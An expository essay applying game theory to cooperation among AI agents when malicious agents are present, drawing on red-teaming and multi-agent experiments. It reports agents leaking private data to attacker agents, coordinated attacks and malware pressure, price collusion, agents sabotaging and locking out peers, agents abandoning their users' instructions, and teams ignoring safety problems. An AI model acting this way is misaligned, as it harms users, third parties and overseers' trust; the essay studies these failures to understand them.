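# Whether cooperation among benign AI systems is stable when malicious systems are present

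## The agents, the games and the question

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks on someone's behalf. It reads and writes messages, runs software, sometimes spends money, and increasingly deals with other agents. Two agents cooperate when each gives something up or takes a risk to reach a result that is better for both. Economists and researchers in distributed computing (the study of many computers working as one system) have long asked whether cooperation can last when some participants try to cheat or do damage, and the same question now applies to AI agents.

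Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a test on an internal Microsoft platform with more than a hundred active agents, which ran on several different models and each acted for a human user. The agents posted in a shared forum, sent each other messages, scheduled meetings and traded goods. Researchers playing the part of an attacker added their own agents through ordinary registration. Other people's agents then handed over private data and passed harmful instructions along. Nobody had built those agents to do harm, but they mostly followed the requests in the messages they received.

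Until recently, the mixing of benign and malicious AI agents was largely a forecast. In February 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announced a study of multi-agent risks by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, said that most of the dynamics in the study had not yet emerged, but expected that large numbers of interacting agents would "soon become the norm". By 2026 Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents only, had 2.6 million registered agents, according to the red-teaming study *Agents of Chaos*, though registered agents are not necessarily active. In August 2026 Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* described the presence of malicious actors as "no longer speculative". It also judged that interactions between agents could plausibly outnumber those that involve people before anyone understands what makes them go well, though its estimate of volume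 is still a guess about the future.

*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) discusses three cases. In the first, OpenAI agents secretly coordinated an attack on the company Hugging Face. In the second, Anthropic agents coordinated while one of them pressed an open-source maintainer to accept malware. In the third, a hacking group split an espionage campaign among Claude sub-agents so that each piece looked harmless. The agents in all three cases worked together rather well and the intended victims were outsiders, so the cases are poor evidence that well-meaning agents fail to cooperate. They do give good reason to think that an agent may be dealing with a capable group that has a harmful aim.

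### Four kinds of agent

A benign agent has goals that include the good of others, and would cooperate with agents like itself. A selfish agent maximises its own payoff and cooperates only when doing so increases that payoff. A faulty agent accidentally departs from its intended behaviour because of a bug, a crash or a bad configuration. A malicious agent defects or commits sabotage regardless of what the others do, for gain or to cause harm.

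Similar lists go back to research on peer-to-peer networks, in which users' own machines do the work of a central server. Shneidman and Parkes (2003), in *Rationality and Self-Interest in Peer to Peer Networks*, sorted the machines, or nodes, into obedient, faulty, rational and irrational ones. The irrational ones included "anti-social" nodes, which hurt others even when doing so leaves them worse off. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, used three classes: Byzantine, altruistic and rational. In distributed computing, a "Byzantine" member of a group is one that may behave arbitrarily, and Aiyer and colleagues apply the term both to broken nodes and to nodes that place a value on harm. Grouping the two makes sense for an engineer, because a protocol that withstands arbitrary behaviour does so whatever the cause. The cryptocurrency-security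 survey *SoK* (2019) describes another line of work, which separates adversarial nodes from those that are faulty with no strategic goal.

The distinction between faulty and malicious agents is worth keeping for AI agents. A faulty agent does not choose when it fails, while a malicious one can choose when to act and which agent to target, and can work with others. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (2026) assumes that an attacker may control several agents, which may agree on their answers in advance. It also treats an agent the attacker planted the same as a benign agent the attacker has taken over. The two are equivalent from the partner's perspective, so an agent can change from benign to malicious in the middle of a conversation.

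None of these schemes has a class that quite fits the benign agent. Aiyer and colleagues define an altruistic node as one that follows the suggested protocol exactly, even when it would benefit from deviating. A benign AI agent, by contrast, can stop helping a partner that cheats, a policy economists call conditional cooperation. Much of what follows depends on how well it can do this.

The distinction between selfish and malicious agents matters most, because it determines which remedies work. Shneidman and Parkes imagine an auctioneer who asks three neighbours in a network to pass on an announcement. All three want to win the auction, so none of them passes it on, and the auctioneer receives only their three bids. Because these neighbours are selfish, a large enough commission on each bid that arrives through them would persuade them to pass the announcement on. A neighbour who wanted the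 auction to fail would not forward it for any commission. Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer (2006), in *When Selfish Meets Evil*, write that malicious players "do not respond to any rules or (financial) incentives". They add that often the only remedy is to defend the system against such players or to keep their number small.

This is too strong as a description of real attackers. Someone who steals wallet data wants money, and would presumably stop if the theft cost more than it brought in. *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design* (2024) notes in a footnote that both Byzantine and honest behaviour may come from maximising *some* utility function. But the defender does not know which function a malicious agent is maximising, and so cannot set the fine or the reward. It is therefore unsafe to design a system that relies on malicious agents responding to incentives, even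 though they may.

Designers also have to prepare for more than one sort of trouble. Aiyer and colleagues note that the traditional Byzantine approach counts every deviation as a fault and requires a limit on the number of faults, which is untenable when every participant can gain by cheating. Systems designed only for selfish participants, on the other hand, may collapse if a single node is broken.

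### Two games

Suppose two agents have agreed to swap search results that each gathered for its own client. Each can send good results (cooperate) or junk (defect), and must choose before it sees what the other sends. The payoffs below, which list the agent's own payoff first and its partner's second, make this a prisoner's dilemma.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
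| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting brings 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects, so it is better either way. Yet two defectors get 1 each, where two cooperators would have had 3. An agent *exploits* its partner when it defects while the partner cooperates, taking the 5 and leaving the partner with 0. Any four numbers in the same order produce the dilemma, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains. These particular numbers also ensure that two agents that take turns exploiting each other average 2.5 a round, less than the 3 from steady cooperation.

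Unselfish players can fall into this trap too. The Stanford entry notes that the payoffs can stand for any goals, and that a group whose members each pursue their goals rationally may all do worse than if they had not. In a single round, a selfish agent looks the same as a malicious one because both defect. They behave differently only when a later round or a penalty gives the selfish agent a reason to cooperate.

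The stag hunt poses a different problem. Two hunters can catch a stag if both go after it, and either can catch a hare alone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives it these payoffs:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent hunts stag** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Agent hunts hare** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the stag hunt, nobody gains by cheating a cooperator, because hunting stag is the best response to a partner who hunts stag. The only reason to hunt hare, which yields 1 whatever the partner does, is doubt that the partner will hunt stag. Brian Skyrms, who wrote *The Stag Hunt*, describes this as a tension between risk and mutual benefit that raises a question of trust. An AI agent is often in this position when it decides whether to start a long joint task with an unfamiliar agent. It doesn't want to cheat, but it could lose all its work if the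 other agent quits.

### Equilibrium, repetition and types

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The prisoner's dilemma has just one, mutual defection. In the stag hunt, it is an equilibrium for both players to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. The definition provides no basis for choosing between them.

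In a repeated game, the same agents play the same round over and over, and each can base its next move on what has happened so far. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, gives the weight of the next round relative to the present one. A payoff of 3 in every round for ever is then worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ). One can read δ as a measure of impatience or as the chance that there will be another round. The Stanford entry reports that John Nash treated these as equivalent in comments on a 1950 experiment in which two people played the dilemma a hundred times. For AI agents, the chance of another round is usually the better reading, since a session can end or an operator can swap one agent for another.

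The simplest strategy that exploits repetition is grim trigger, in which an agent cooperates until its partner defects once, then defects against that partner in every later round. Suppose the discount factor δ is 0.9 and the partner plays grim trigger. An agent that always cooperates gets a discounted total of 30. An agent that defects at once gets 5 now and at best 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of at most 14. If δ is 0.1, the two totals are about 3.3 and 5.1, so defecting gives the higher total. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) state in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that two players who both use grim trigger are in equilibrium, and cooperate forever, if the discount factor is high enough.

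The folk theorem, a family of theorems, extends this far beyond one strategy. It shows that patient players who can observe each other well enough can sustain cooperation in a repeated game. But cooperation is only one of many possible equilibria. Roughly, any feasible set of average payoffs can be an equilibrium if each player gets more than the others could hold it to by acting together against it. In the prisoner's dilemma above that floor is 1, because an agent that always defects never gets less. Endless mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so patience makes cooperation possible without making it likely. Conitzer and Oesterheld count this surplus of equilibria among the reasons why repetition does not settle the problem of cooperation between AI systems. Another reason is that some games happen only once.

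All of this assumes that the players know what kind of players they face. Game theorists drop that assumption by giving each player a *type*, a piece of private information that may include what the player wants. A partner might be benign with one probability and malicious with another. The malicious share, m, is the fraction of a population that is malicious, or the probability that a given partner is. Some models also include a commitment type, a player who always takes the same action whatever the incentives, such as a malicious agent that always defects.

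The value of m is hard to set. Game theorists normally assume that the players know the odds of each type. Aiyer and colleagues instead have their selfish nodes assume that the largest permitted number of Byzantine nodes is present and behaving in the most damaging way. This pessimistic assumption is reasonable on an open platform, because the attacker can choose m if registering a new agent costs almost nothing.

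### What a Nash equilibrium leaves open

A cooperative arrangement can be a Nash equilibrium and still be vulnerable to a group, because the definition considers only one deviating player at a time. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) illustrates this with a game in which each of n players picks 0 or 1. If all pick 0, everyone gets 1. If exactly two pick 1, those two get 2 each and the rest get nothing. In every other case, everyone gets nothing. All picking 0 is a Nash equilibrium, since a player who deviates alone drops from 1 to 0. But any two players who deviate together double their own payoffs and leave everyone else with nothing. An attacker who runs two agents on the same platform can easily coordinate them to do this.

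The definition also assumes that every player has the payoffs in the table. Halpern uses the file-sharing network Gnutella to show how this can go wrong. Users had no obvious reason to share files, since sharing used bandwidth and risked a lawsuit, and almost 70 per cent of them shared none. Yet the network worked, with the top 1 per cent of sharing hosts supplying nearly half of all responses. Halpern suggests that those hosts may have enjoyed providing everyone else's music, in which case their real payoffs differed from the ones an analyst would have written down.

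Malice is the same error with the sign reversed. Put two agents in the stag hunt above, both hunting stag and earning 2. This is a Nash equilibrium, and the reason is that an agent which switches to hare drops from 2 to 1. Now let one of them be malicious. It switches anyway, gives up the 1, and leaves its partner with 0. The calculation behind the equilibrium was correct and protected nobody, because it concerned what deviators lose, and the partner needed to know what deviators could do to *it*. (Halpern's name for the missing property is t-immunity: no player who sticks to the plan is worse off if up to t others do not.)

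Moscibroda and colleagues adjust the definition slightly. In their Byzantine Nash equilibrium, only the selfish players must have no reason to change their strategies, and the malicious ones may do anything. The selfish players judge by the losses they perceive, since they may not know where the malicious players are or whether there are any. A group can therefore be in equilibrium while its actual losses are much higher than any of its members expects.

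### Three questions in one

Asking whether cooperation among benign agents is stable when malicious ones are present combines three questions whose answers can differ. The first is whether benign agents cooperate with each other. The second is whether they exploit a defector when they meet one or are exploited by it. The third is whether their cooperation survives when defectors are present.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that always cooperate earn 3 a round with each other, but with a malicious partner they earn 0 every round while it earns 5. Agents that always defect cannot be exploited, but they never cooperate, so they earn only 1 a round with each other as well as with malicious partners. Agents that play grim trigger earn 3 a round with each other, and with a malicious partner they earn 0 in the first round and 1 in each round after that. The threat of permanent defection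 does not deter a malicious agent, but carrying it out limits the victim's losses, provided that the victim can recognise the same partner when they next meet.

We also can't safely assume that benign agents cooperate with each other. In Anthropic's experiments, copies of the same Claude model sabotaged one another once they had incompatible tasks. A benign agent can also exploit another benign agent if it mistakes its partner for an attacker and defects first as a precaution. It then gets a payoff of 5 and its partner gets 0, just as if it were an attacker.

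Survival can mean two things. In the narrower sense, cooperating remains an agent's best choice even though a share m of its possible partners will defect. In the wider sense, cooperation persists over time (biologists call this evolutionary stability) as owners see how their agents perform and keep, copy or replace them. Agents that always cooperate could keep treating each other well while an attacker drained their resources, until their owners switched them off.

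## Whether shared goals are enough for cooperation

Suppose for now that there are no malicious agents. The best argument that benign agents will then cooperate can be illustrated with the two agents that swap search results. If each cares as much about its partner's payoff as about its own, both try to maximize their combined payoff. Adding the two payoffs in each cell therefore gives a new table with one number per cell, which both agents try to maximize.

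| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 6 | 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5 | 2 |

For an agent that counts both payoffs equally, cooperating with a cooperator yields 6 and defecting yields 5. If the partner defects, cooperating yields 5 and defecting yields 2. Cooperation is better either way, which makes it a *dominant* choice. Defecting against a cooperator still gives the defector 2 extra points, but the partner loses 3, so the total falls. This holds without a second round, reputation or trust, even if the agents don't know each other's goals.

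Agents have to care about each other a good deal to cooperate reliably. Suppose an agent values each point its partner gets at a fraction w of a point of its own. Defecting against a cooperator gains the agent 2 points and loses its partner 3, so the agent prefers to cooperate only if w is above two-thirds. Cooperating with a defector loses the agent 1 point and gains its partner 4, which is worthwhile if w is above a quarter. An agent with a w of one-half therefore wants to defect when its partner cooperates and to cooperate when its partner defects. Two such agents have to settle which of them will exploit the other, a problem two selfish agents don't have because both defect.

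*When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* (2006) uses a simple model to show that altruism can create coordination problems of this kind where selfish agents have none. It also shows that agents who care somewhat about each other can end up with lower total welfare than selfish ones. That doesn't happen with the payoffs in the search results, where one-sided exploitation gives a total of 5 and mutual defection only 2. Still, a benign agent may care about the good of others, but not enough to make cooperation dominant.

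### A common goal with several equilibria

Even full concern for the partner is not always enough for cooperation. Suppose that junk results do damage, so that an agent that sends good results and receives junk gets −4 instead of 0. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the agents' combined payoff is now 6 if both cooperate, 1 if only one does and 2 if neither does. An agent that expects its partner to defect can raise the combined payoff from 1 to 2 by defecting too, so mutual defection is now an equilibrium even between agents that care only about their combined payoff.

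Economists study groups with shared goals in team theory, which Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed. Radner (2018), in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a team as a group of decision-makers who share interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information. The economist Theodore Groves notes that a standard team has no incentive problem, because its members have no conflict of interest. Fines and rewards therefore don't address the members' difficulty, which is coordinating their decisions.

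For example, two agents keep one hospital's patient records, and each can write them in an old format or a new one. The numbers are the value of each outcome to the hospital, which is all either agent cares about.

| | Partner uses new format | Partner uses old format |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent uses new format** | 8 | 0 |
| **Agent uses old format** | 0 | 5 |

If both agents use the old format, neither can improve the result by switching alone, because that lowers the payoff from 5 to 0. An agent that thinks its partner will switch with probability p should switch if 8p is more than 5(1 − p), which means if p is above 5/13, or about 38 per cent. If two benevolent agents both put p below that figure and calculate correctly, they both keep the old format, and the hospital gets 5 instead of 8.

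The best outcome is always an equilibrium, because if a combination of actions gives the highest possible total, no agent can raise the total by changing its own action. But worse combinations can be equilibria too. Engineers who design systems with several controllers call these equilibria *person-by-person optimal*, and *Centralized Versus Decentralized Team Games of Distributed Stochastic Differential Decision Systems* (2013) points out the analogy with Nash equilibrium. *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals* (2025) proves that every such equilibrium is also best for the team if the members share one smooth, convex cost function. Such a function is shaped like a bowl, so at any point above the bottom some member can reduce the cost by changing its own action. The result doesn't cover a choice between two file formats, because there is nothing halfway between them.

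Philosophers disagree about how serious this is. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) considers moral theories that give everyone the same aims. People who all follow such a theory may settle on a worse outcome than the best one available, but they would also be following it if they settled on the best one. Parfit concludes that the theory is indeterminate, because it merely fails to steer people towards the best outcome rather than steering them away from it.

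Hayward (2023) argues in *Doing Our “Best”?* that agents who each pick the best act open to them, taking everyone else's behaviour as given, can do worse than agents who reason as members of a group. In Hayward's example, a graduate named Henry wants to do as much good as possible. Political reform would do the most, but only if many people worked for it, so an advisory organisation tells Henry to earn money and give it to charity instead. Henry's equally idealistic friends follow the same advice. The reform then has no chance, largely because everyone who might have worked for it heard that it would fail. But Henry realises that group reasoning is better only if the others use it too, since campaigning alone would be wasted effort, and Henry can't know whether they will.

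Talking ought to solve much of this. Members of a team have no reason to lie to each other, so in the hospital one message proposing a switch at noon would be enough. Experiments with language models suggest that coordinating by talking is harder than this, at least when each agent has different information. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four held favoured the wrong option, and the facts that would have corrected the mistake were divided among them. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the right option in about 85 per cent of episodes, compared with only 17 to 36 per cent for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. The agents shared a goal and could talk freely, so most of these failures came from facts that an agent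 kept to itself or that the others disregarded.

Similarity helps agents when they only have to match each other, for example on file formats, but it is a handicap when they have to divide up work. When Anthropic started thirty agents on the same model at the same moment and asked them to build a game together, eighteen of them gave their separate lines of work the same name. Similarity can also make agents fail at the same time, as when Anthropic's agents all defected at once in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

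### Agents that work for different people

Most AI agents act for a *principal*, such as a user or a company, rather than aiming at total welfare. "Benevolent" may then mean benevolent to that principal.

Parfit shows that this kind of benevolence brings back the prisoner's dilemma. Aims are *agent-relative* if they differ from one agent to another, as when each parent aims at the good of their own child. Suppose two parents cannot communicate, and each can either save their own child from some harm or save the other's child from a somewhat greater harm. Whatever the other parent does, each child suffers less if its own parent saves it. But if both parents do this, both children suffer the greater harm instead of the lesser one they would have suffered if each parent had saved the other's child. This happens even though neither parent is selfish. Parfit applies the same argument to the two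 prisoners of the original story, with their lawyers choosing for them. If each lawyer puts their own client first, both clients are worse off than if neither lawyer did. Parfit writes that the problem comes from giving priority to someone, and that "it makes no difference whether this is given to oneself or others".

The lawyers' case closely fits AI agents. Suppose each of the two agents that swap search results cares only about its own client, and the payoffs in the original table are benefits to the clients. Defecting is still better for an agent's client whatever the other agent does, so both agents send junk and each client gets 1. To cooperate, an agent must also care about the other client, and by the earlier calculation it must give that client at least two-thirds of the weight it gives its own. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025) imagines a milder version in which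 every agent aims at effective aid delivery, but the agents must still negotiate over airspace, routes and resources under time pressure. Agents with the same overall objective can still disagree about how to allocate aircraft.

Parfit thinks true two-person prisoner's dilemmas are rare, because people can usually respond to each other later, but that versions with many people are common. Suppose ten agents with ten different clients all use one database, and each has found a different error in it. Reporting an error takes 3 minutes of the client's time and saves every client, including that one, 1 minute. If all ten agents report, each client gains 7 minutes. If one agent stays silent while the other nine report, its client gains 9. Whatever the others do, an agent's client is 2 minutes better off if the agent stays silent, but if all ten stay silent, no client gains anything.

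Parfit proposes changing the duty so that each agent ought to contribute if it believes that at least k agents will. Here k is the smallest number of contributors whose clients do better than if nobody had contributed. In this case k is 4, since four reports save each client 4 minutes and contributing takes 3 minutes from the contributor's client. A developer could train agents to follow this rule. But Parfit stresses that an agent following it still does worse for its own client than it could, and a client who pays for the agent may well prefer one that free-rides.

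Agents in experiments have overused shared resources without being malicious. When Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and no way to coordinate, they flooded it with thirty automatic requests a second to get their own jobs through. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) studies language-model agents that draw on a shared energy reserve. Each withdrawal can meet one agent's current demand, but many similar withdrawals leave less for everyone later. The study classes this as a coordination failure.

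Agents with different principals can also escape the dilemma, but their cooperation may harm other people. Anthropic tested this with Bertrand competition, a pricing game in which sellers of the same product each set a price and buyers prefer the cheapest. Each seller gains by slightly undercutting the rest, so in a single round competition drives the price down towards cost. Between three and eight agents played, all with the same wholesale cost and each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. After Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

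The sellers are fully cooperating, because each gives up the profit from undercutting so that all of them can do better, but their cooperation harms the buyers. These agents were selfish by design, so the result does not show that benign agents would form a cartel. Still, it illustrates why the welfare argument has to count everyone the agents affect, since an agent that adds up only the sellers' payoffs would favor the cartel.

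### Mistaking a conflict for an attack

Agents with different tasks may also misjudge each other. In the sabotage experiment, which Anthropic calls a "turf war", three instances of the same Claude model each ran on a separate virtual machine, a simulated computer. A fourth machine held a Python program, and each instance had instructions to rewrite it in a different language, though it could not be moved to all three at once. At first, none of the instances knew about the others. Anthropic watched them for four hours and ran 120 episodes with each model. It had already seen similar behaviour in real use.

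Every model Anthropic tested quickly assumed that the other agents were impeding its work on purpose. The agents grew more aggressive in protecting their own work and sabotaging the others' work. They shut each other out of the machine, repeatedly stopped each other's programs and disguised their own. In reasoning that Anthropic published, one agent running on Mythos Preview noted that cutting off the others' access might hurt "real colleagues", and weighed that against letting the conflict go on forever.

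None of these agents was malicious, but they mistook conflicting tasks for malice. Suppose an agent starts out thinking that there is a 5 per cent chance that a stranger is malicious, and that a malicious stranger would certainly interfere with its work. When a stranger does interfere, the agent should consider how often a *benign* stranger would do the same. If a benign stranger would interfere 1 per cent of the time, the chance of malice rises to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01), or about 84 per cent. If a benign stranger would interfere 10 per cent of the time, the chance is about 34 per cent. If a benign stranger has an incompatible task, it will interfere every time, so the interference is no evidence of malice and the chance stays at 5 per cent. An agent that overlooks incompatible tasks will therefore overestimate the chance that others are malicious. If it retaliates, the others will find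 real sabotage, which reinforces the error.

The models differed greatly in how the conflict ended. Anthropic classed an episode as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all of them agreed on a way to stop. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or were among the dozens that never settled. Anthropic attributes this to the older models repeatedly failing to consider the goals of others.

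Agents reached truces when they recognised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They wrote apologies into the files or the record of changes, cleaned up their own harmful code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. In one of these notes, an Opus 4.8 agent conceded that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had behaved badly.

Some of the Mythos 5 agents settled the matter without a human by holding a contest to see which language gave the fastest program, and the losers handed over the codebase. The agent that favoured Rust had looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but would probably give Rust an advantage. The contest ended the conflict, but it was an odd sort of success for the losing agents' users, because those agents abandoned their instructions, apparently without asking them.

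The 98 per cent figure describes how episodes ended, and some were violent before then. In a number of runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force, then undid the damage and made peace. Anthropic concludes that an agent's willingness to get on with others is independent of its other capabilities, and that more capable models can also take forceful action faster. The evidence for complete independence is somewhat weak, since a highly capable model made peace almost every time. But the evidence does support the narrower claim that a model can be very good at getting its way before it is good at judging whether it should.

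### Whether better models are the answer

Several writers hold that aligned agents (agents that individually behave as their developers intend) can still fail as a group. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that an agent can match its specification perfectly and still take part in a harmful collective process, because interaction among many agents can have several equilibria and nothing guarantees that the agents will reach a good one. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* warns that failures of cooperation could be catastrophic "even among aligned AI agents". The hospital and lawyer examples show that such failures are at least possible, but experiments are needed to find out how often they happen.

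*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with teams built from the same model on twelve tasks that set business goals against ethical ones. On average, the teams did better on the business goals and worse on the ethical ones. For the model Opus 4.1, refusals by single agents explained about a fifth of the gap on ethical goals. When some agents in a team declined to work on a dubious business proposal, the others stopped emailing them and kept cooperating with each other, so the work went ahead despite the objection.

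Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The goals were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and to spend at most $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents could not meet both goals and had to choose. A lone agent running on Mythos Preview chose to catch a share of cases about 59 percentage points higher than a team of one manager and eight programmers on the same model did.

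The agents in these teams all had the same goals, and none was adversarial. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the finished program was safe, and when they found a problem they more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as somebody else's job. A group chat and mutual review did not reliably help. Teams did best when the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system and gave one agent the authority to enforce them, including in other agents' code.

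The agents may never have been fully aligned. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that alignment has to be established anew at each level of organisation, but it acknowledges that none of the studies it cites shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. This is a fair objection to the claim that perfectly aligned agents fail together. It matters less to someone deciding whether to deploy a team, because the same model behaved better alone.

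There is some evidence that these problems will fade as models improve. Mythos 5 made truces and succeeded in pooling scattered facts, and newer models were better at spotting a lying source in another of Anthropic's tests. When Anthropic had up to eighty agents build a game, the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of changes to the shared code that were never merged, often because they conflicted. Newer models got most of their changes merged, but Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so mainly by keeping to their own files and hardly working together. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and got its changes merged.

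The sepsis task shows the opposite pattern. The gap between a lone agent and a team was about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 points for Opus 4.1, compared with 35 for Opus 4.6, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 59 for Mythos Preview. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so there is no steady trend in either direction. Improvement in one kind of cooperation seems to predict little about improvement in another.

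The Cooperative AI Foundation gives reasons to distrust results from simple games with language models: the models' behaviour changes with the wording, they may know the games from training, and they may recognise that they are being tested. The turf war and the sepsis task are far more like real work, but agents may recognise those as tests too. The three agents in each turf war also ran on the same model, so an agent that reasoned its way to a truce could expect the others to do the same. Agents from different developers would have less in common. The Mythos 5 agents also faced only benign opponents, so an agent that stopped fighting was safe.

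## How many saboteurs a cooperating group can tolerate

A single saboteur can ruin an arrangement that suits everyone else, as Halpern illustrates with a bargaining game. In the game, n agents negotiate. If all stay, each gets 2. An agent that leaves gets 1, and if even one leaves, those who stay get 0. With two agents, this is the stag hunt again, and staying corresponds to hunting stag.

Self-interested agents have no reason to leave this arrangement, alone or as a group, because each already gets the highest payoff in the game. But a saboteur may leave even if it gains nothing. In a group of ten, one agent that leaves loses 1 point and makes the other nine lose 18 points in total.

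Cooperation is more fragile in larger groups. Suppose that in a group of n agents, each of the others leaves with probability m, independently of the rest. The chance that they all stay is (1 − m)ⁿ⁻¹, so a selfish agent expects 2(1 − m)ⁿ⁻¹ from staying and 1 from leaving. It should stay only if the chance that everyone else stays is above one half. This requires m to be below 50 per cent with one partner, about 7.4 per cent with nine others, and about 0.7 per cent with ninety-nine.

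An agent that weighs everyone's payoff equally will tolerate more risk before leaving. If the other nine all stay, its departure cuts the total payoff from 20 to 1, whereas staying in a group that has already broken up loses only 1 point. It should therefore stay if the chance that the others all stay is above 5 per cent, which allows an m of up to about 28 per cent. Benevolence makes the group less likely to break up out of fear, but it doesn't protect the agents who stay when another leaves.

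### Resilience and immunity

*Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) defines resistance to greed and resistance to sabotage separately. An arrangement is *k-resilient* if no coalition of up to k players can gain by departing from it together. It is *t-immune* if no group of up to t players can hurt the rest, whatever they do. The stag hunters in the earlier example lacked t-immunity. Staying at the bargaining table is k-resilient for every k, but it is not even 1-immune, because one player can hurt the others by leaving.

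In symbols, let σ be the strategies the players have agreed on and uᵢ the payoff of player i. The agreement is t-immune if, for every set T of at most t players, every behaviour τ they might adopt, and every player i outside T,

uᵢ(σ, except that T plays τ) ≥ uᵢ(σ).

An equilibrium is *(k,t)-robust* if it is t-immune and no coalition of k players can gain by deviating, whatever t other players do, even if they help the coalition. Nash equilibrium is the case where k is 1 and t is 0.

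Under the 2006 definition, an arrangement fails if a coalition can deviate in a way that benefits even one of its members. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, also use a weaker version, in which an arrangement fails only if every member of the coalition benefits. The stricter version suits AI agents better, because someone who runs three agents will let two of them lose a point each so that the third can gain five. Under the weaker definition, an arrangement that allows this would count as stable.

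The 2006 paper also shows how to design a resilient protocol. Suppose two agents each hold half of a key and need both halves to use it. If both learn the key, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one learns it, that agent gets 5, and if neither does, each gets 1. In a single exchange, a selfish agent would take its partner's half and withhold its own. So a trusted party deals out fresh halves in every round, and these are genuine only with probability α. The agents can't tell whether the halves are genuine until they combine them, and if either agent withholds, the exchange ends. An agent that withholds gets 5 with probability α and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 4α on average, compared with 3 for sharing. Sharing is therefore at least as good when α is at most one half. If α is one half, the exchange takes two rounds on average.

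A malicious agent would withhold in the first round anyway. Half the time it alone would learn the key, and the rest of the time neither agent would. The design ensures that agents gain nothing by cheating, which is all that resilience requires, but it doesn't protect the partner from an agent that cheats anyway.

Immunity is easy to achieve if nobody cooperates, but in both the bargaining game and the prisoner's dilemma that equilibrium is worse for everyone than cooperation. An agent that leaves the bargaining table gets 1 whatever the others do, so everyone leaving is t-immune for any t. No coalition smaller than the whole group gains by staying, either. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is also immune, because a partner that unexpectedly cooperates only raises the defector's payoff.

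For cooperation itself to be immune, it must still work when some agents leave. Suppose it succeeds as long as at least n − t agents remain, and each of them still gets a payoff of 2. Then t saboteurs can leave without lowering the others' payoffs. But the others now have to agree on who is still taking part, and a saboteur can tell half of them that it is staying and the other half that it is leaving.

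### Agreement when some members lie

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this problem. Several generals surround a city and can communicate only by messenger. One of them, the commander, orders the others, called lieutenants, to attack or retreat. Some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. The loyal lieutenants must all obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent.

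Three generals, one of whom may be a traitor, can't guarantee both that loyal lieutenants obey a loyal commander and that loyal lieutenants all do the same thing. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 has to attack, because the commander is loyal. Now suppose the commander is the traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2 honestly reports hearing "retreat". Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, can't tell them apart, and so attacks again. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 has to follow the commander's order to retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants do different things.

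The argument extends to bigger groups. Suppose some procedure let a group of 3t or fewer generals cope with t traitors. Three generals could then follow it by dividing the group's roles among themselves, with each taking at most t. If one of the three were a traitor, the procedure would still work, because he would control no more than t roles. But three generals can't cope with one traitor, so no such procedure exists. Lamport and colleagues show that approximate agreement, such as getting the loyal generals to attack within ten minutes of each other, is just as hard as exact agreement.

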